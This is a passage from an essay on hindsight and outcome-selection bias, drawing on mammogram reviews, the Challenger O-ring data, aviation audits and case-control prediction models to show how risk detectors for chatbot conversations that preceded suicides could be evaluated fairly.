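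In Norway, Hovda and colleagues (2021) classified 1,010 interval cancers in an informed review, in which the reviewers knew about the cancer. They judged that 24% had been missed and that another 28% had shown minimal signs. Even knowing the outcome, then, the reviewers classed only about half of the cancers with visible signs as missed. In a similar review of cancers found at a later screening, *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer*, Hovda and colleagues (2020) classed 22% as missed and cautioned that visible findings did not necessarily mean the screening had failed.

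McCann (1999), in *Radiological review of interval cancers in Stockholm*, describes a Swedish study that compared two ways of reading the same cases. Moberg and colleagues mixed the earlier films of 59 women with interval cancers with 416 other screening films, most of them normal. Reviewers did not see the later films that showed the cancer, and a case counted as missed only if they picked out the correct site. With the films mixed, the three sets of readings classed 15%, 15% and 12% of the interval cancers as missed. When reviewers read the interval cancers without any other films, the figures were 27%, 27% and 25%.

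Blind, mixed reading therefore roughly halved the share of cancers classed as missed, a difference of about seven cancers per reading. One unit often chose the wrong area or even the wrong breast, so the reviewers apparently had to find the cancer themselves in the unmixed reading too. If so, knowing that every film came from a woman who later had cancer was alone enough to nearly double the apparent number of misses. People labelling a set made up only of fatal conversations would have the same clue.

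Mixing in normal films also made it possible to count false alarms. The reviewers wrongly recalled 3%, 8% and 11% of the normal cases, which makes their success with the cancers less impressive. Requiring a location also affected the scores. In the unmixed reading, one unit chose the wrong place almost as often as the right one, so counting every recall as a success would have nearly doubled its score.

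The result depended heavily on which readings the researchers counted. Four of the 59 cancers (7%) were picked out by every unit under both methods, while 20 (34%) were picked out by at least one reviewer in the unmixed reading. McCann notes that studies elsewhere, with one cancer film to every three others, had reported figures from 4% to 56%. A reported share of missed cancers therefore means little without a description of how the reviewers read the films, and the same is true of reviews of chatbot conversations.

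Blind reading can also test an expert's claim about a single case. Semelka, Ryan and colleagues (2010), in *Objective Determination of Standard of Care*, took a CT scan from a settled lawsuit over a trauma patient. The plaintiff's four expert witnesses had identified three findings in the spine that the original radiologist had not reported. The researchers sent the scan with five others to 31 radiologists who knew nothing about the lawsuit or the outcome. Nineteen of them reported one of the three findings, a fractured vertebra, and none reported the other two.

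Semelka and colleagues conclude that the blind readers did not confirm the experts' interpretation. That is right for two of the findings, but the third was a fracture that the original radiologist overlooked and most of the blind readers saw. Blind review can support a complaint as well as undermine one, so both sides in a chatbot lawsuit have good reason to accept it.

### The procedure applied to a transcript

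In this procedure, researchers hide the outcome and everything that happened after the index time, mix the harmful cases with harmless ones at a ratio they later publish, and make readers commit to a score and a location before learning any outcomes. They should report false alarms on the harmless cases alongside the detection rate.

One difficulty in applying this to chatbots is that nothing can confirm that a particular message was a warning, the way a later scan or biopsy can confirm where a tumour was. Semelka and colleagues' design could help with this problem. A reviewer who knows the outcome would first list the messages someone should have noticed, and researchers would then count how many readers who don't know the outcome pick the same ones.

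Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has given her cat to her sister, then asks for help with a letter ending her lease. She dies by suicide the following week, and a reviewer who knows this names the message about the cat as the missed warning. Researchers cut the conversation off at a point set by a fixed rule and mix it with seven others. One of these is from a man who gave away his dog before moving abroad and came to no harm. Thirty readers score each conversation for risk from 1 to 5 and identify the message that most influenced their score.

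If 24 readers give the woman's conversation a 4 or 5 and point to the cat, the reviewer has a strong case that the danger was visible. If only 6 do, and 5 respond the same way to the man and his dog, the message was a poor warning and the reviewer probably noticed it because of the death. This tests a claim about one message, and measuring a detector's sensitivity and false positive rate would take many conversations of both kinds.

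Researchers need to select the harmless conversations carefully. Cooper describes a British inquiry into deaths after surgery whose organisers chose the first operation each surgeon performed every day as a comparison case. They realised only later that many surgeons schedule their simpler operations early. A researcher who took each user's first conversation of the day could easily make a similar mistake, since people may talk to a chatbot about different things in the morning and late at night.

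Some judgments were already recorded before the outcome was known. Two radiologists independently score every mammogram in the Norwegian programme, and Hovda and Hofvind (2023) examined the scores given before diagnosis for 2,230 cancers. A chatbot company could similarly examine its classifier's stored scores and its moderators' notes from before an incident.

### Readers who expect to find disease

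Critics can object that even a blind reading differs from routine work. The readers know they are taking part in a review and that the set probably contains more cancers than an ordinary day's films, so they may look harder or call more findings suspicious.

Littlefair and Mello-Thoms (2016), in *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall*, gave 33 radiologists the same 47 chest X-rays, 10 of which contained a nodule, with different background information. The radiologists raised significantly more false alarms when told that the patients had previously had cancer than when told that the patients were applying for visas, but they did not find significantly more of the real nodules. Expecting disease seems to have made them more willing to call something abnormal without making them better at recognising nodules.

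Gordon, Borugian and Warren-Burhenne (2006), in *A True Screening Environment for Review of Interval Breast Cancers*, tested whether radiologists would class fewer cancers as missed if they did not know they were taking part in a review. They changed the identifying details on the earlier films of 21 women with interval cancers and added the films to the daily work of three experienced radiologists, never more than one a day. The radiologists, unaware of the review, classed 3 of the 21 cancers (14%) as missed. In the standard review at the same centre, radiologists knew they were reading a special set, which had 17 to 20 interval cancers per 80 normal films. That review had classed 6 of the 21 (29%) as missed.

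With so few cases, a difference of three cancers could easily be chance. Gordon and colleagues also list support for radiologists facing lawsuits among the uses of their result, and radiologists have an obvious interest in a low figure. Still, the difference is in the direction the objection predicts, so an ordinary blind review probably still overstates how many cancers a radiologist would have found on a normal day. Even so, it is a much better guide than an informed review. If hardly any blind reviewers notice a sign, the objection implies that even fewer radiologists would have noticed it on a normal day.

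How far the objection applies to chatbots depends on whether a classifier or a person is checking the conversations. A classifier that scores conversations one at a time gives a transcript the same score whatever else is in the set, but the problem can return if people choose its alarm threshold on a set with too many harmful cases. Human moderators can come to expect trouble, but the conversations they routinely read already include a disproportionate share of harmful ones, because an automated system has usually flagged them. A realistic test for moderators would copy the mix in their queue rather than the mix in all traffic.

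A company could also follow Gordon and colleagues and place old conversations in that queue with the dates and names changed. It would have to make sure that a moderator's decision about a test case never set off a real call to a parent or the police, and keep the number of test cases small, since reviewing each one takes moderators' time away from users who may need help now.

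## Flight: the Challenger chart, accident reports and the observation of ordinary flights

Accident investigators usually start from a disaster and work backwards, but people can also make the mistake of looking only at bad cases before a disaster happens. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers and managers argued for three hours about whether it was too cold to launch the space shuttle Challenger safely. They looked at earlier flights with damaged seals in the booster rockets, and among those flights temperature seemed to make no difference. Challenger launched the next morning and broke apart after 73 seconds, killing its crew of seven.

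### The flights missing from the chart

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them, known as field joints, and a leak of hot gas there could destroy the shuttle. The forecast for launch time was 31°F (about −1°C). Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, worried that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joints in time. On the coldest earlier flight, the joints had been at 53°F (about 12°C).

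According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, managers compared the temperatures of flights with damaged seals and left out the flights without damage. Seven flights had damage in a field joint, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. The coldest had three damaged seals, the warmest had two, and the others had one each. The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley describe these points as forming a U shape in the introduction to their 1989 analysis, which Cherry reproduces in *Challenger*. People in the discussion concluded from this shape that the flight history showed no effect of temperature.

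Including the undamaged flights changes the pattern. *Case study*, a textbook chapter on the Challenger disaster, lists all 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA could inspect.

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53 to 63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66 to 70°F | 10 | 2 |
| 72 to 81°F | 9 | 1 |

The Commission's table gives different temperatures for two undamaged flights, but the counts are the same. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be 7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20, or about 1 in 250.

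Four of the seven damaged flights were at 63°F or below, while none of the 16 undamaged flights was that cold. The first figure looks unremarkable alone and becomes a warning only when compared with the second. Outcome selection can make danger look easier to detect than it was, but here, looking only at damaged flights hid a useful sign. Similarly, a remark that appeared in four of seven conversations before a suicide would be easy to dismiss if nobody checked how rarely it appeared in other conversations.

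Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of an event changes with some other quantity. Fitting that kind of model to the 23 flights gives, for a joint temperature of T degrees Fahrenheit:

chance of field-joint damage = 1 / (1 + e^(0.232 × T − 15.04))

The estimated chance of O-ring damage is about 9% at 75°F, 49% at 65°F and 94% at 53°F. At 31°F it is above 99.9%, though that figure extends the curve 22 degrees below the coldest previous launch. The seven damaged flights alone could not produce such a curve because they all had the same outcome.

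Damage is also much less serious than disaster, and all seven of those flights returned safely. The three statisticians made a separate estimate for catastrophic field-joint failure, putting the chance at 13% or more for a launch at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F.

A change in the leak test, rather than the cold, might have caused the damage. Before a launch, technicians tested the seals by forcing air between the two rings in each joint, and from early 1984 they used a higher pressure on the field joints. The Rogers Commission thought the higher pressure could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. Field joints were damaged on 1 of the 8 inspected flights before the change and on 6 of the 15 after it. All four cold flights came after the change, so the cold might have seemed harmful only because those flights had the harsher test.

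Comparing flights tested at the same pressure can separate the two explanations. Among the 15 later flights, all 4 cold ones had damage, but only 2 of the 11 warmer ones did. The sample is small, but the temperature pattern clearly remains. In a set of conversations, a matched control likewise holds constant something else that might explain the difference.

### What the engineers knew that night

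Accounts of the Challenger launch often imply that someone forgot to plot the undamaged flights. Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, argued that the engineers could have prevented the launch with a clear chart of the full flight history. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) reply in *Tufte and the Morton Thiokol Engineers on the Challenger* that he misunderstood both the engineers' reasoning and their data. Boisjoly had a personal stake in the question because he was one of the engineers who had opposed the launch.

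A lecture version of the reply, the Online Ethics Center's *Representation and Misrepresentation*, states that the engineers knew the joint temperatures for only two past launches. They had asked for more data in September 1985 but had not received it. Someone would also have had to calculate each joint temperature, because a joint that had stood in the cold for days could be much colder than the air. On the flight with the 53°F joint temperature, the air was about 66°F at launch. According to Online Ethics Center material by Boisjoly, the engineers had less than an hour to prepare their charts.

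This conflicts with the account by Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, in which a plot of all seven damaged flights played an important part in the discussion. The engineers' version fits better with what Thiokol's Al McDonald told the Rogers Commission. He said that NASA found the temperature data inconclusive because the second-worst leak past a field-joint seal had happened at about the highest launch temperature. That argument depends on only two flights, one at 53°F and one at 75°F. The seven-point chart may therefore be partly a product of hindsight, although in both versions the discussion left out the flights with no damage.

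The engineers did have physical evidence. On the 53°F flight, hot gas left black soot along 80 degrees of arc on one joint and 110 degrees on another. The soot on the 75°F flight was light grey and covered only 30 to 40 degrees. In a laboratory test, the engineers compressed a ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart. The ring kept contact with the metal at 100°F, lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and lost it for more than ten minutes at 50°F. But the seals had held in four motors fired on the ground with joints between 47 and 50°F, and Robison and colleagues concede that the test results were mixed.

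On that evidence, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F. NASA asked the company to reconsider, and Thiokol's managers approved the launch. According to the lecture version, the engineers had to prove the flight unsafe, when normally someone would have had to show it was safe. This made the missing flights much more important, because inconclusive data became a reason to launch.

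The Rogers Commission concluded that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the engineers' opposition and would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts. That may be right, but Fischhoff's students got this kind of retrospective guess about other people's judgment wrong.

Good outcomes had also distorted judgment for years. Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the rings. When it burned them and the shuttle still returned safely, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable. They treated each safe return as evidence that the previous decision had been sound, much as doctors in the Dutch experiment were more willing to accept poor care when the patient did well.

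### A turn towards the mountains

In December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 flew into a mountainside near Cali, Colombia. In *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (2002), the safety researcher Sidney Dekker uses the official investigation to show how hindsight can turn a confusing flight into a simple story of mistakes.

The investigators traced a series of errors back to the crew's decision to accept a different runway, and blamed haste. The flight had left Miami almost two hours late. During the descent the captain asked the first officer to keep the speed up. About ten minutes later the controller offered a straight-in approach, and the two pilots agreed in four seconds. The first officer remarked that they would "have to scramble to get down".

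Dekker objects that the investigators took these fragments from more than half an hour of flying and put them together because they fitted the idea of haste. Each remark had its own context, and a great deal happened between one remark and the next.

The aircraft later turned left towards the mountains. Boeing listed the indications of the turn available to the crew, including a bank of about 16 degrees, moving heading indicators, a displaced course needle and, if they had selected it, a map display with a curved path. Dekker distinguishes between information that was available and what people could realistically have noticed while doing several other things. An investigator who knows that the turn was fatal can go straight to the instruments that showed it.

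Investigators also tend to describe a flight as a series of forks at which the crew took the wrong path, such as accepting the new runway when they could have refused it. Dekker argues that people in the situation rarely face such a clear choice, because they see many ways the flight could continue and don't know where any of them leads. Often they are carrying on with what they were already doing.

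His alternative is to ask why each action made sense at the time. An investigator first sets out the events in order, using the language of the people who do the job, then reconstructs what the crew's instruments showed as the situation changed. After that, the investigator works out what the crew were trying to achieve and what they were paying attention to. A review of a moderator's decision could follow the same order, showing the messages as they arrived along with the other cases waiting in the queue.

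Dekker holds that people's actions must have made sense to them, or they would not have taken them. This principle is good for understanding a decision but less useful for judging one, because it is probably true of careless crews as well as careful ones.

Reconstruction also does not correct for outcome selection, because investigators reconstruct flights that went wrong. The Cali investigators found that one pilot had made a computer entry without checking it or getting the other pilot's approval, contrary to procedure. Dekker points out that crews also depart from procedure on flights without accidents. Finding out how common these departures are requires watching crews who land safely.

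### Observers on ordinary flights

Airlines observe ordinary flights through line operations safety audits, in which a trained observer sits in the cockpit on a scheduled flight and records what happens. Delta Air Lines and the University of Texas began developing the method in 1994, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. AIN (2018) reports that an organisation founded by one of the method's developers had helped more than 80 operators collect about 25,000 observations by 2018.

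An airline chooses which flights to observe before anyone knows how they will end. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, IranAir's audits covered at least ten flights of each aircraft type, on both domestic and international routes. Ten flights are enough to detect common problems but not rare ones. If crews made a particular error on 1 flight in 20, ten observations would miss it about 60% of the time.

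A crew may behave better with an observer behind them. The US Air Force Safety Center tries to limit this in its version of the audits by recording no names, punishing nobody and excluding flights on which someone is checking or training the crew. FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), the US regulator's guidance for airlines, makes the audits voluntary and does not require airlines to share the results. If crews still behave better when observed, the audits underestimate how many errors they normally make.

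Even so, observers record many errors. *The NOTECHS+*, a paper on rating the teamwork and judgment of flight crews, summarises a study by Thomas at a South-East Asian airline. Observers recorded 508 errors in 323 observations of normal operations, about 1.6 per observation. Crews failed to notice almost half of the errors and dealt effectively with less than a quarter.

Observers also record threats, which are difficulties outside the crew's control, such as bad weather. In the first audit at IranAir, 73% of flights had at least one threat, with an average of 2.19 per flight and a maximum of seven, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Accident investigators could truthfully report that a crew faced two threats and made two errors, but the same description would fit many flights that landed safely.

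Airlines have two other common sources of information about ordinary flights. Flight data monitoring routinely analyses aircraft recordings, whatever happened on the flight. It can cover far more flights than observers can, but the recordings show what the aircraft did, not what the pilots noticed or intended. Confidential reporting programmes can fill that gap by letting staff describe errors and hazards in their own words. However, staff can report only what they noticed, so if crews elsewhere miss the same share of their errors as those in Thomas's study, almost half of their errors would never appear in the reports.

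A chatbot company's stored conversations resemble the flight recordings, because they exist whether or not anyone comes to harm.

### How a common error can predict almost nothing

According to *Evaluating Flight Crew Performance by a Bayesian Network Model*, human error contributes to 70% to 80% of aviation accidents, and about 60% of those cases involve the flight crew. Crew error therefore plays a part in roughly 42% to 48% of all accidents. These percentages don't show how likely a crew that makes errors is to crash, because they are calculated only from accidents.

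If the 508 errors in Thomas's audit study were scattered at random over the 323 observations, about 79% of observations would include at least one. The share of accidents with crew error is lower, probably because the two sets of figures count different things rather than because crew error is a sign of safety. Accident investigators list errors that they believe contributed to the crash, while audit observers record errors whether or not they had any effect. Errors may also cluster on certain flights, which would make the true share of ordinary flights with an error lower than 79%.

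To find out whether an error predicts accidents, someone would have to count it in the same way on both kinds of flight. The useful quantity is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = share of accident flights with the error / share of safe flights with the error

Multiplying the overall odds of an accident by this ratio gives the odds of an accident on a flight where the error occurs. For a risk detector, the same ratio is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. In the invented example below, one flight in a million ends in an accident.

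| Invented example | Accident flights with it | Safe flights with it | Likelihood ratio | Accidents per million flights with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped cross-check | 80% | 70% | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Unusual instrument disagreement | 20% | 0.1% | 200 | 200 |

The skipped cross-check would appear in four out of five accident reports, but flights with a skipped cross-check would be barely more dangerous than average. The instrument disagreement would multiply the risk of a crash by 200, though only 1 in 5,000 flights with the disagreement would crash. It would also be missing from 80% of accident reports, so a warning based on it would miss those accidents.

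In practice, audits show how often errors occur on safe flights but not on accident flights, because at one accident per million flights, 25,000 observations would be expected to include 0.025 accidents. Data on accident flights have to come from investigations. A fair comparison of the two error rates would require the same coders to review both kinds of flight, mixed together and without knowing the outcomes, as in the Swedish mammogram study.

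Dekker (2006) criticises error counting in *Doctors Are More Dangerous Than Gun Owners*. He rejects the assumption that a system stays safe as long as people's behaviour remains within the limits of an error-classification tool, and would rather study how people create safety through their work. His objection is a reason not to treat an airline's error count as a measure of its danger, but anyone who calls an error a warning sign still needs a comparison with safe flights.

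### Finding a cause and predicting an accident

Accident investigators can answer that they are trying to prevent accidents, not build a predictor. The Rogers Commission described its objective as preventing the failure from happening again and, as far as possible, reducing other risks. A single accident can be enough for that purpose. If investigators can establish how a joint leaked, engineers can redesign it without knowing how many flights with the same joint were safe.

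The 75°F flight shows how predicting leaks from temperature differs from judging whether the seals were reliable. Gas got past a seal in warm weather, so the flight was a counterexample for anyone using temperature to predict leaks. But Robison and colleagues also concluded from it that the seals were unreliable even at a normal temperature, which supported redesigning the joint more than waiting for a warmer day.

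The cause of a single accident can still be hard to establish. Even with laboratory tests, internal memos and boosters recovered from earlier flights, the Commission had to consider both cold and leak-test pressure as reasons for the damage. Dekker accepts that asking what people could have done differently may help to find countermeasures, but warns that the answer does not explain why they acted as they did. Investigators may also identify a real cause but propose a remedy that does little good, and it would take later flights to show this.

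In a report for the US regulator, Ma, Pedigo and colleagues (2011) describe accident investigation as important for discovering major breakdowns. They describe observing normal work as a way around the problem that failures are rare. Chatbot developers can divide the work similarly. If a log from a fatal case shows that a chatbot stopped offering crisis helplines after several hundred messages, an engineer could, without a comparison group, try to reproduce the failure, fix it and check that the fix works. But the engineer could not conclude from the same log that people who send several hundred messages are in danger.

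As with police referrals, how much evidence a remedy needs depends on how much harm it does if it is unnecessary. Postponing Challenger until the joints reached 60°F would have delayed and embarrassed NASA somewhat, so even a much weaker suspicion would have justified the wait. Grounding the shuttle for a redesign was a harder decision, because it would have stopped flights for about two years. Restoring a missing helpline message is more like the postponement, and few people would demand a study of false alarms first.

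## Tests and prediction models built backwards from the diagnosis

Accident investigators need to compare crashes with safe flights, but a badly chosen comparison can also mislead. Medical researchers learned this when diagnostic tests that had looked excellent in early studies later disappointed doctors. Those studies often started with people whose diagnosis was already settled. Developers of prediction models have since made a similar mistake by counting back in time from an illness to choose which records to give a model.

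### Very ill patients and very healthy ones

In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978), David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein asked why so many tests had failed after a promising start. One of their examples was carcinoembryonic antigen, a substance in the blood that doctors had hoped would reveal bowel cancer. They argued that a test can look more accurate than it is when a study includes too narrow a range, or spectrum, of people. Advanced cancers are usually easier to detect than early ones, and healthy volunteers tend to get fewer false positives than patients with other bowel diseases. In practice, doctors need the test for people with vague symptoms, who may have an early cancer or something harmless.

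Researchers measure this inflation with the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity (s) and the false positive rate (f) in one number:

diagnostic odds ratio = [s / (1 − s)] / [f / (1 − f)]

A test that flags 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy ones has a diagnostic odds ratio of 4 / 0.25, or 16, while a useless test has a ratio of 1. The relative diagnostic odds ratio divides the ratio found with one study design by the ratio found with another, so a value of 1 means that the design made no difference.

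Lijmer and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, analysed 184 studies. Those that tested people known to have the disease and a separate control group had diagnostic odds ratios 3.0 times as high as those that tested ordinary patients (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). Rutjes and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, estimated that these ratios were 4.9 times as high in studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls. Their confidence interval, 0.6 to 37.3, was too wide to rule out either no inflation or a very large one.

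Suppose a test flags 80% of ill patients and 20% of the others in an ordinary clinic. With a threefold inflation, a study could report the same 80% sensitivity but a false positive rate of about 8%. A clinic that planned for 8% would face 2.6 times as many false alarms as it expected.

An evaluator who compares conversations that preceded suicides with requests for recipes has built the same kind of study. Almost any detector could separate the two. With matched controls, everyone in the comparison wrote about despair, and the detector has the much harder task of separating those who died from those who lived.

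### Two models rebuilt from insurance records

Matching can also cause problems when developers train a model on the matched data. *Design matters in patient-level prediction* (Reps, Ryan and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of building a model from medical records. A case-control study starts with people who developed a condition (the cases) and finds others who did not (the controls). A cohort study starts with everyone eligible at a given moment and follows them to see who develops the condition.

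The researchers rebuilt two published case-control models, for dementia and type 2 diabetes, using US insurance records. They then applied the models to millions of later patients at an ordinary medical visit and checked who was diagnosed in the next three years. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen case a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

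| Case-control model | AUC on its own kind of data | AUC at ordinary visits | Average predicted risk | Patients later diagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | 0.657 | 0.560 | 23.95% | 0.84% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.833 | 0.733 | 7.7% | 2.8% |

The dementia model did badly mainly because its developers had matched every case with controls of the same age and sex, so it could not learn that age matters. A cohort model that could use age scored 0.897 on the same patients. Among people aged 80 to 84, where age could help very little, the two models scored almost the same, with 0.631 for the cohort model and 0.629 for the case-control model. Similarly, a detector trained on conversations matched for length could not learn whether length is a warning sign.

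The huge overestimate of dementia risk has a simpler cause. About 24% of the people in the training data had dementia, because the developers had chosen roughly four controls for each case, and the model learned that share as if it were normal. Developers can correct for this if they know the real base rate:

corrected odds = predicted odds × (real odds of the condition / odds in the training data)

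A patient with the average predicted risk of 23.95% would have a corrected risk of about 0.85%, very close to the observed average. The correction doesn't change the AUC, because the model still ranks patients in the same order.

The diabetes result is more favourable to the case-control design. At ordinary visits, the case-control model did as well as the cohort model, which had an AUC of 0.727. Building it backwards had made it look better than it was without making it worse at ranking patients. Reps and colleagues also found that the model used records of sugar in the urine, which may be a symptom of diabetes the patient already has. Its developers had included records up to the day before the diagnosis, when doctors may already have been investigating the disease.

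### Counting back from the event

Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal bias in case-control design*, call the problem with dates "temporal bias". It arises when researchers observe cases mostly close to the event, which gives late signs too much weight. It can occur even if researchers have chosen the right people, because it depends on when they observe each person.

The researchers illustrate this with Lyme disease, which starts with a tick bite, continues with a spreading rash and can end in arthritis. The doctors who first described the disease in the 1970s studied only patients who had already developed arthritis. They recognised the rash as a warning sign but missed the tick bite because it had happened too long before. A doctor relying on their findings would have had no reason to worry about a patient with a fresh bite.

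Counting back also leaks information from the future. To select someone's records from three months before a heart attack, a researcher has to know when the heart attack happened. Even if the records contain nothing written after that point, the choice of month depends on the heart attack. A doctor seeing the same patient cannot know that the heart attack is three months away. The controls have no heart attack to count back from, so the researcher has to assign them an arbitrary date.

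Yuan (2020), in *Robust Predictions With Observational Data*, a doctoral dissertation, sets out the theory formally. In a simplified version, suppose that warning signs build up steadily over L weeks, from a strength of 0 to a strength of 1 at the moment of crisis. A test on the last w weeks and a check at a random moment in the build-up would find these average strengths:

last w weeks: 1 − w / (2L)

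random moment: 1/2

If the signs build up over 26 weeks, a test on the final week would find an average strength of 0.98, almost twice what a random check would find. If the signs instead appeared at full strength at the start and stayed there, both averages would be 1. The size of the bias therefore depends on how the signs develop, which researchers often don't know because they have looked only at the end.

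In one example, Yuan and colleagues reanalysed a study that had measured a blood protein, lipoprotein(a), in patients arriving at hospital with a heart attack. They simulated several ways the protein might have risen beforehand. When the simulated rise was gradual, the protein's association with heart attacks shrank to between 17% and 64% of the reported size. These figures depend on assumed histories, since nobody had measured the protein in those patients over time, but they show how uncertain an association can be when it is based on a single late measurement.

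Different time windows may also explain why two studies of olive oil disagreed. A Spanish team asked about the year before a heart attack and found that people who consumed the most olive oil were at lower risk. An Italian team asked about the two years before and found no such effect. Yuan and colleagues simulated both designs with records from nearly 100,000 participants in a study of US nurses. The protective effect appeared with the one-year window, but with the two-year window only 41% of the simulated studies found a statistically significant result. Two chatbot companies could likewise disagree about the same detector if one tested it on the week before a crisis and the other on the three months before.

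### Predicting childbirth from January's records

Yuan and colleagues then trained models to predict childbirth, an event whose build-up is well understood. They used US insurance claims from 2015 for 30,000 women who gave birth between February and December and 30,000 women of similar age and location who did not give birth that year. The models used one month of each woman's diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions.

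In the case-control version, that month was three months before the birth, or before a matched date for women who did not give birth. In the cohort version, it was January for everyone. The researchers combined these in three ways.

| Month used for training | Month used for testing | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before the birth | Three months before the birth | Highest |
| Three months before the birth | January | Collapsed |
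| January | January | In between |

The second row shows what would happen if a developer built a model backwards from the diagnosis and then released it. Anyone who saw only the first row would expect an excellent model.

Three months before giving birth, a woman is about six months pregnant, and her medical records contain many signs of it. In January, the records of a woman who will give birth in March contain similar signs, but a woman who will give birth in November has not yet conceived. If births were spread evenly from February to December, 27% of them would fall between October and December, and no model could predict much about those births from January's records.

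Most of the collapse came from missed births. The model trained on visibly pregnant women predicted with high confidence that many women who later gave birth would not, while the model trained on January's records gave appropriately uncertain predictions for them. This matters for safety because people may stop looking after a confident "no".

Both sets of records came from the same women, so the choice of people cannot explain the difference between the designs. But half of the women gave birth, a far larger share than in real use, where even the January model would have had much lower precision. Yuan and colleagues also describe childbirth as an extreme case. Pregnancy begins at a definite moment, whereas despair may deepen slowly, come and go, or turn into a crisis within hours.

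### The last week before a crisis

Nobody can identify the last week before a suicide attempt while it is happening, just as nobody can identify the last fifty messages before an attack. But a detector that runs all the time will read that week when it arrives. This is an important difference from the childbirth test, in which the model had only one chance, in January. If a detector flags 80% of final weeks in a fair sample, it should flag about 80% of them in use, and it may also flag some users earlier. But a flag on the last day may come too late for anyone to help, so the evaluator also needs to measure how early the flags come.

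Running all the time also gives a detector many more chances to be wrong. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of harmless weeks. A test with one week from each harmless user would show a false positive rate of 1%. Over a year, if the errors were independent, the detector would flag 1 − 0.99⁵², or 41%, of harmless users at least once. The real share would probably be lower because errors tend to cluster in the same users. Someone who writes dark fiction, for example, may trigger a flag every week. To learn how many people would receive a needless call, an evaluator has to follow harmless users for as long as the detector would monitor them.

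A cohort design with index times set by a fixed rule avoids counting back from the outcome. The evaluator also has to define a correct flag in advance, for example as one followed by a crisis within 30 days. Without that definition, a flag six months before a suicide attempt could count as an early warning or a false alarm, depending on what the evaluator hoped to find.

When only a few logs are available, Yuan and colleagues' other remedies may be more practical. Researchers can count back a random length of time in each case, as long as the range reaches the start of the build-up, or they can take several windows from the same person. Both methods require the whole log. If a family or lawyer hands over only the final weeks, they have already chosen the index time, and the evaluator cannot undo that.

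### Which hospital admissions to learn from

*Estimating Real World Performance of a Predictive Model* (Major, Jethani and Aphinyanaphongs, 2019) reports a similar comparison for a model that doctors might use in practice. The researchers wanted to predict, at admission to a New York hospital, whether a patient would die or enter a hospice within a year, so that doctors could discuss palliative care earlier.

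The researchers developed two models from admissions chosen in different ways. For the backward model, they started from each patient's death, or from the last contact with survivors, and kept only the admission closest to one year earlier, which discarded about 75% of the admissions. For the forward model, they took admissions as they occurred, including repeat visits, and then checked what happened over the following year. They tested both models on the same 17,868 admissions from 2017.

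| | Selected backwards from the outcome | Selected forwards from admission |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions used for development | 23,579 | 92,148 |
| AUC in 2017 | 83.2% | 88.3% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve in 2017 | 41.6% | 56.5% |

The area under the precision-recall curve summarises a model's precision across all levels of sensitivity. It is more informative than the AUC when the outcome is rare, because false alarms among the many healthy people can greatly reduce precision while barely changing the AUC.

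Selecting backwards removed much of what makes the real task difficult. Real patients return several times as their condition worsens, or die within days of a first admission. But the forward model also had almost four times as many admissions to learn from, and Major and colleagues attribute its better performance to the larger sample. Training a third model on 23,579 admissions chosen at random from the forward set would have shown how much of the 14.9-point gap came from sample size.

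The backward design was also a poor guide to where the hospital should set the alarm. The researchers chose thresholds that reached a given precision on test data, then applied them to data from 2017. With the backward design, precision and sensitivity both changed sharply, and the direction depended on the threshold. With the forward design and test data from a later year than the training data, the 2017 results were usually somewhat better than predicted. The backward test sets contained only 192 and 348 deaths, so chance may account for part of the instability.

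Even the 2017 data did not quite represent real admissions. Major and colleagues left out 11,514 of that year's 29,382 admissions because they did not know whether the patient had survived the year. They kept an admission if the patient was known to have died, but survivors needed a full year of follow-up, so deaths were probably over-represented. Chatbot companies would have the same difficulty with users who stop writing.

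The timing of a prediction can matter as much as the choice of patients. *Clinical Analytics Prediction Engine (CAPE)* describes a model for predicting death in hospital that had an AUC of 0.91 on past records. On new patients, the AUC was 0.89 at discharge but 0.77 at "Door + 4", presumably four hours after arrival. The 0.77 is probably the figure that matters most to doctors, because a prediction of death in hospital is of little use at discharge.

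Testing on old records does not always inflate results, though. Brajer, Cozzi and colleagues (2020), in *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, tested a model that predicts at admission whether a patient will die in hospital, using data on 75,247 hospitalisations. Its AUC ranged from 0.84 to 0.89, with similar results on past records and on new patients. The index time was admission, which staff can recognise when it happens, and this probably helped.

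An accurate alert can still be badly timed. *Development, implementation, and prospective validation of a model to predict 60-day end-of-life* reports on a model that made 41,728 predictions and raised 104 alerts in nine months of live use. The researchers judged 27 of the alerts ill-timed, including 11 for patients who were already entering a hospice. Death or hospice care followed 50 of the other 77. The 11 hospice patients may well have died soon after their alerts, so a test that checked only outcomes could have counted those alerts as successes.

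### Case summaries written after the diagnosis

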